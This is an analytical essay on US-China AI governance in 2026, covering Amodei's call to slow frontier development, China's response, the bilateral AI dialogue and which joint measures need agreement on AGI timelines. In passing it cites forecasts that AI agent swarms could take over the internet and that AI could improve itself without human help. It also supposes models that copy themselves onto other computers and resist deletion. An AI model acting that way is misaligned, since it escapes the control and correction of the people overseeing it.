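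People can support caution about AI without expecting AGI soon. Huang Tiejun supported the 2023 call for a pause while expecting AGI around 2045. Xi Jinping asks that AI remain under human control without saying when control might fail, and China's governance frameworks also address loss of control without giving a date. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster urged the two countries to guard together against misuse and loss of control, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中美同意建立AI对话机制*, and the commentary as reported gave no date.

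### The September 2026 dispute over slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei called for companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Noahpinion reports that he attributed his increased worry to the attack on Hugging Face and the possibility that AI would soon improve itself without human help. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed with him.

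The Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Amodei predicted a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. He wrote that slowing down worldwide would require cooperation with China. But he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a "grave danger", and he wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

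Asked about the essay two days later, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. He did not say which fears he meant, but his mention of confrontation suggests that he was objecting to the warning about a Chinese lead rather than to Amodei's forecast about the internet. The state-run Global Times made that objection openly in an editorial that called the essay a Cold War playbook.

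The reply is therefore poor evidence that Beijing expects the danger later than Amodei does. That same week, China's minister of state security called for faster work on a system for managing AI's security risks. The most prominent person to play down calls for a slowdown was an American, Donald Trump, who said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United States was ahead.

The size of the American lead limits Amodei's proposal. In a passage that Qian quotes, he argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and both countries would otherwise progress at the same speed. If the Americans halve their speed, China will catch up in 16 months, by which time the Americans will have delayed their own progress by eight months. They would then have to speed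 up again to avoid being overtaken, unless China had slowed down too.

Whether eight more months to prepare are worth the effort depends heavily on when someone expects the danger. They add two-thirds to the preparation time of someone who expects it in a year, but about 3% for someone who expects it in 2050.

Qian doubts that any American lead would feel large enough to permit a slowdown. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls would increase the lead and so make slowing down more comfortable. When she asked how large the lead would have to be, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from American policy that the answer is "the larger, the better".

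She thinks the obstacle is mostly psychological. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones on general measures of capability, but Americans keep finding other reasons to think China is about to catch up:

- **Talent.** Some well-known researchers have returned to China. But of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.
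- **Electricity.** China generates about twice as much as the United States. Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, however, and more power does not make up for a shortage of advanced chips.
- **Data.** The Chinese state and Chinese companies collect a great deal. But Chinese accounts for only about 1.1% of web content, and the specialised data that now matter most are not something a country gets just by watching its citizens.

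Noahpinion takes the more common view that the United States is "only just barely" ahead. Even if Qian is right about the size of the lead, she has shown only that the people she asked could not say how large a lead would be enough. Any lead can seem too small without a set figure, but an American government could choose one, such as a year on an agreed index, and slow development whenever the lead was larger.

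Later expected dates for AGI in China would make an American slowdown less risky. If Chinese leaders doubt that AGI is near and are putting their effort into factories and hospitals, they are less likely to rush to overtake a slower America. They would also have less reason to accept a costly slowdown themselves. Americans who argue that China is not racing and that it will never agree to slow down could therefore be right about both, but China's refusal would be less alarming if it is not racing.

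### What the two governments agreed

In May 2026, during Trump's state visit to China, the two governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). Their trade negotiators worked out the details. The Chinese commerce ministry said that Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng would lead the dialogue and that they held the first session during talks between 20 and 23 September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

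The leaders' meeting in Washington that week confirmed the arrangement. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), China's official account, reports that the two sides agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, meet again in November and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House's account included the same channel and added that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

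Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House called its AI talks with China the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to Lianhe Zaobao, the Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording but did not adopt it. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name of the talks does not show that either government expects machines far beyond human ability soon.

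The two governments also prefer different forums. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？* reports that a journalist asked Guo on 28 September whether a channel for incidents was closer to Washington's limited approach than to China's broader plans for ethical rules and human control. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, but that China was also willing to talk to the United States directly.

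On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange their best methods of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards in a television interview that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi spoke in more general terms, according to a Xinhua report relayed by Global Times, calling for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure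 that AI always stays under human control (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" for AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody explained what the guardrails would be or when negotiators would discuss them. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a four-point declaration in Shenzhen that included a dialogue on nuclear risks but nothing on AI, according to the list in Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026).

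The negotiators scheduled the next session of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a column for the Chinese news site Caixin, that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

### Which measures need agreement on dates

Two governments can share most of these measures without agreeing on when AGI will arrive.

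| Measure | Need to agree on dates? | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious incidents | No | A common definition of "serious", and trust that the other side will not exploit a report |
| Exchanging test methods | No | Care not to reveal how to cause the harm |
| Human involvement in major military action | No | A common idea of what counts as involvement, and some way to check |
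| Duties before release that depend on test results | No | Common danger levels and testers whom both sides trust |
| Slowing development together | Yes, roughly | Proof that both sides have slowed, and agreement on who may stay ahead |

Incidents involving both countries' models have already happened. Whether officials expect AGI in 2028 or 2060, they want a warning if an American agent is attacking a Chinese hospital.

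Duties that depend on test results may even be easier to agree on when expected dates differ. Suppose the two governments consider a rule against releasing any model that can copy itself onto other computers and resist deletion until independent testers have checked its safeguards. Someone who expects such models next year will want the rule urgently. Someone who expects them in 2045 will think the rule restricts almost nothing for nearly twenty years, and so has little reason to refuse it.

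A joint slowdown is harder because its drawbacks begin immediately. Companies would lose sales and patients might wait longer for new drugs, while the benefit depends on how close the danger is. The two governments don't have to expect the danger in the same year, but both would have to think it is close enough to justify these losses.

### Different dates or mistrust

Different expected dates for AGI could obstruct cooperation by making the same event seem more urgent to one country than to the other. After the attack on Hugging Face, an American who expected AGI in a year might have wanted an emergency agreement, while a Chinese official who expected it later might have wanted better security for test environments. Each could then think the other wasn't taking the incident seriously, or was using it for some other purpose.

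But mistrust would make it hard for the two countries to slow down together even if everyone agreed on dates. Sheehan calls the "prisoner's dilemma" between them real. Both may be safer if both slow down, but each is tempted to continue while the other stops, and knows the other is too. If both expected AGI soon, they would see the danger as more urgent but also fear losing the race more.

The disputes of 2026 fit this explanation better. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that each country wants to prevent the other from holding a technological chokepoint over it. She said it is unclear, from Beijing's side, what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. An American rule further limiting that access took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp,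 China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Bessent treated a safety concern as a reason to compete, arguing that keeping ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Bessent has said much the same. That arrangement might be enough for incident reports, which weaken neither side's position. It would be a poor basis for a slowdown, because China would have to accept staying behind.

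In the published accounts of the 2026 meetings, the two governments disagree about chips, the name of the dialogue and the role of the United Nations, but not about when AGI will arrive. This is decent but not conclusive evidence that mistrust has so far mattered more than differences over dates. Negotiators may have disagreed about dates in private, and they have agreed only on measures for which dates hardly matter. If they ever discuss how long to slow development, they will find it hard to avoid saying when they expect the danger.
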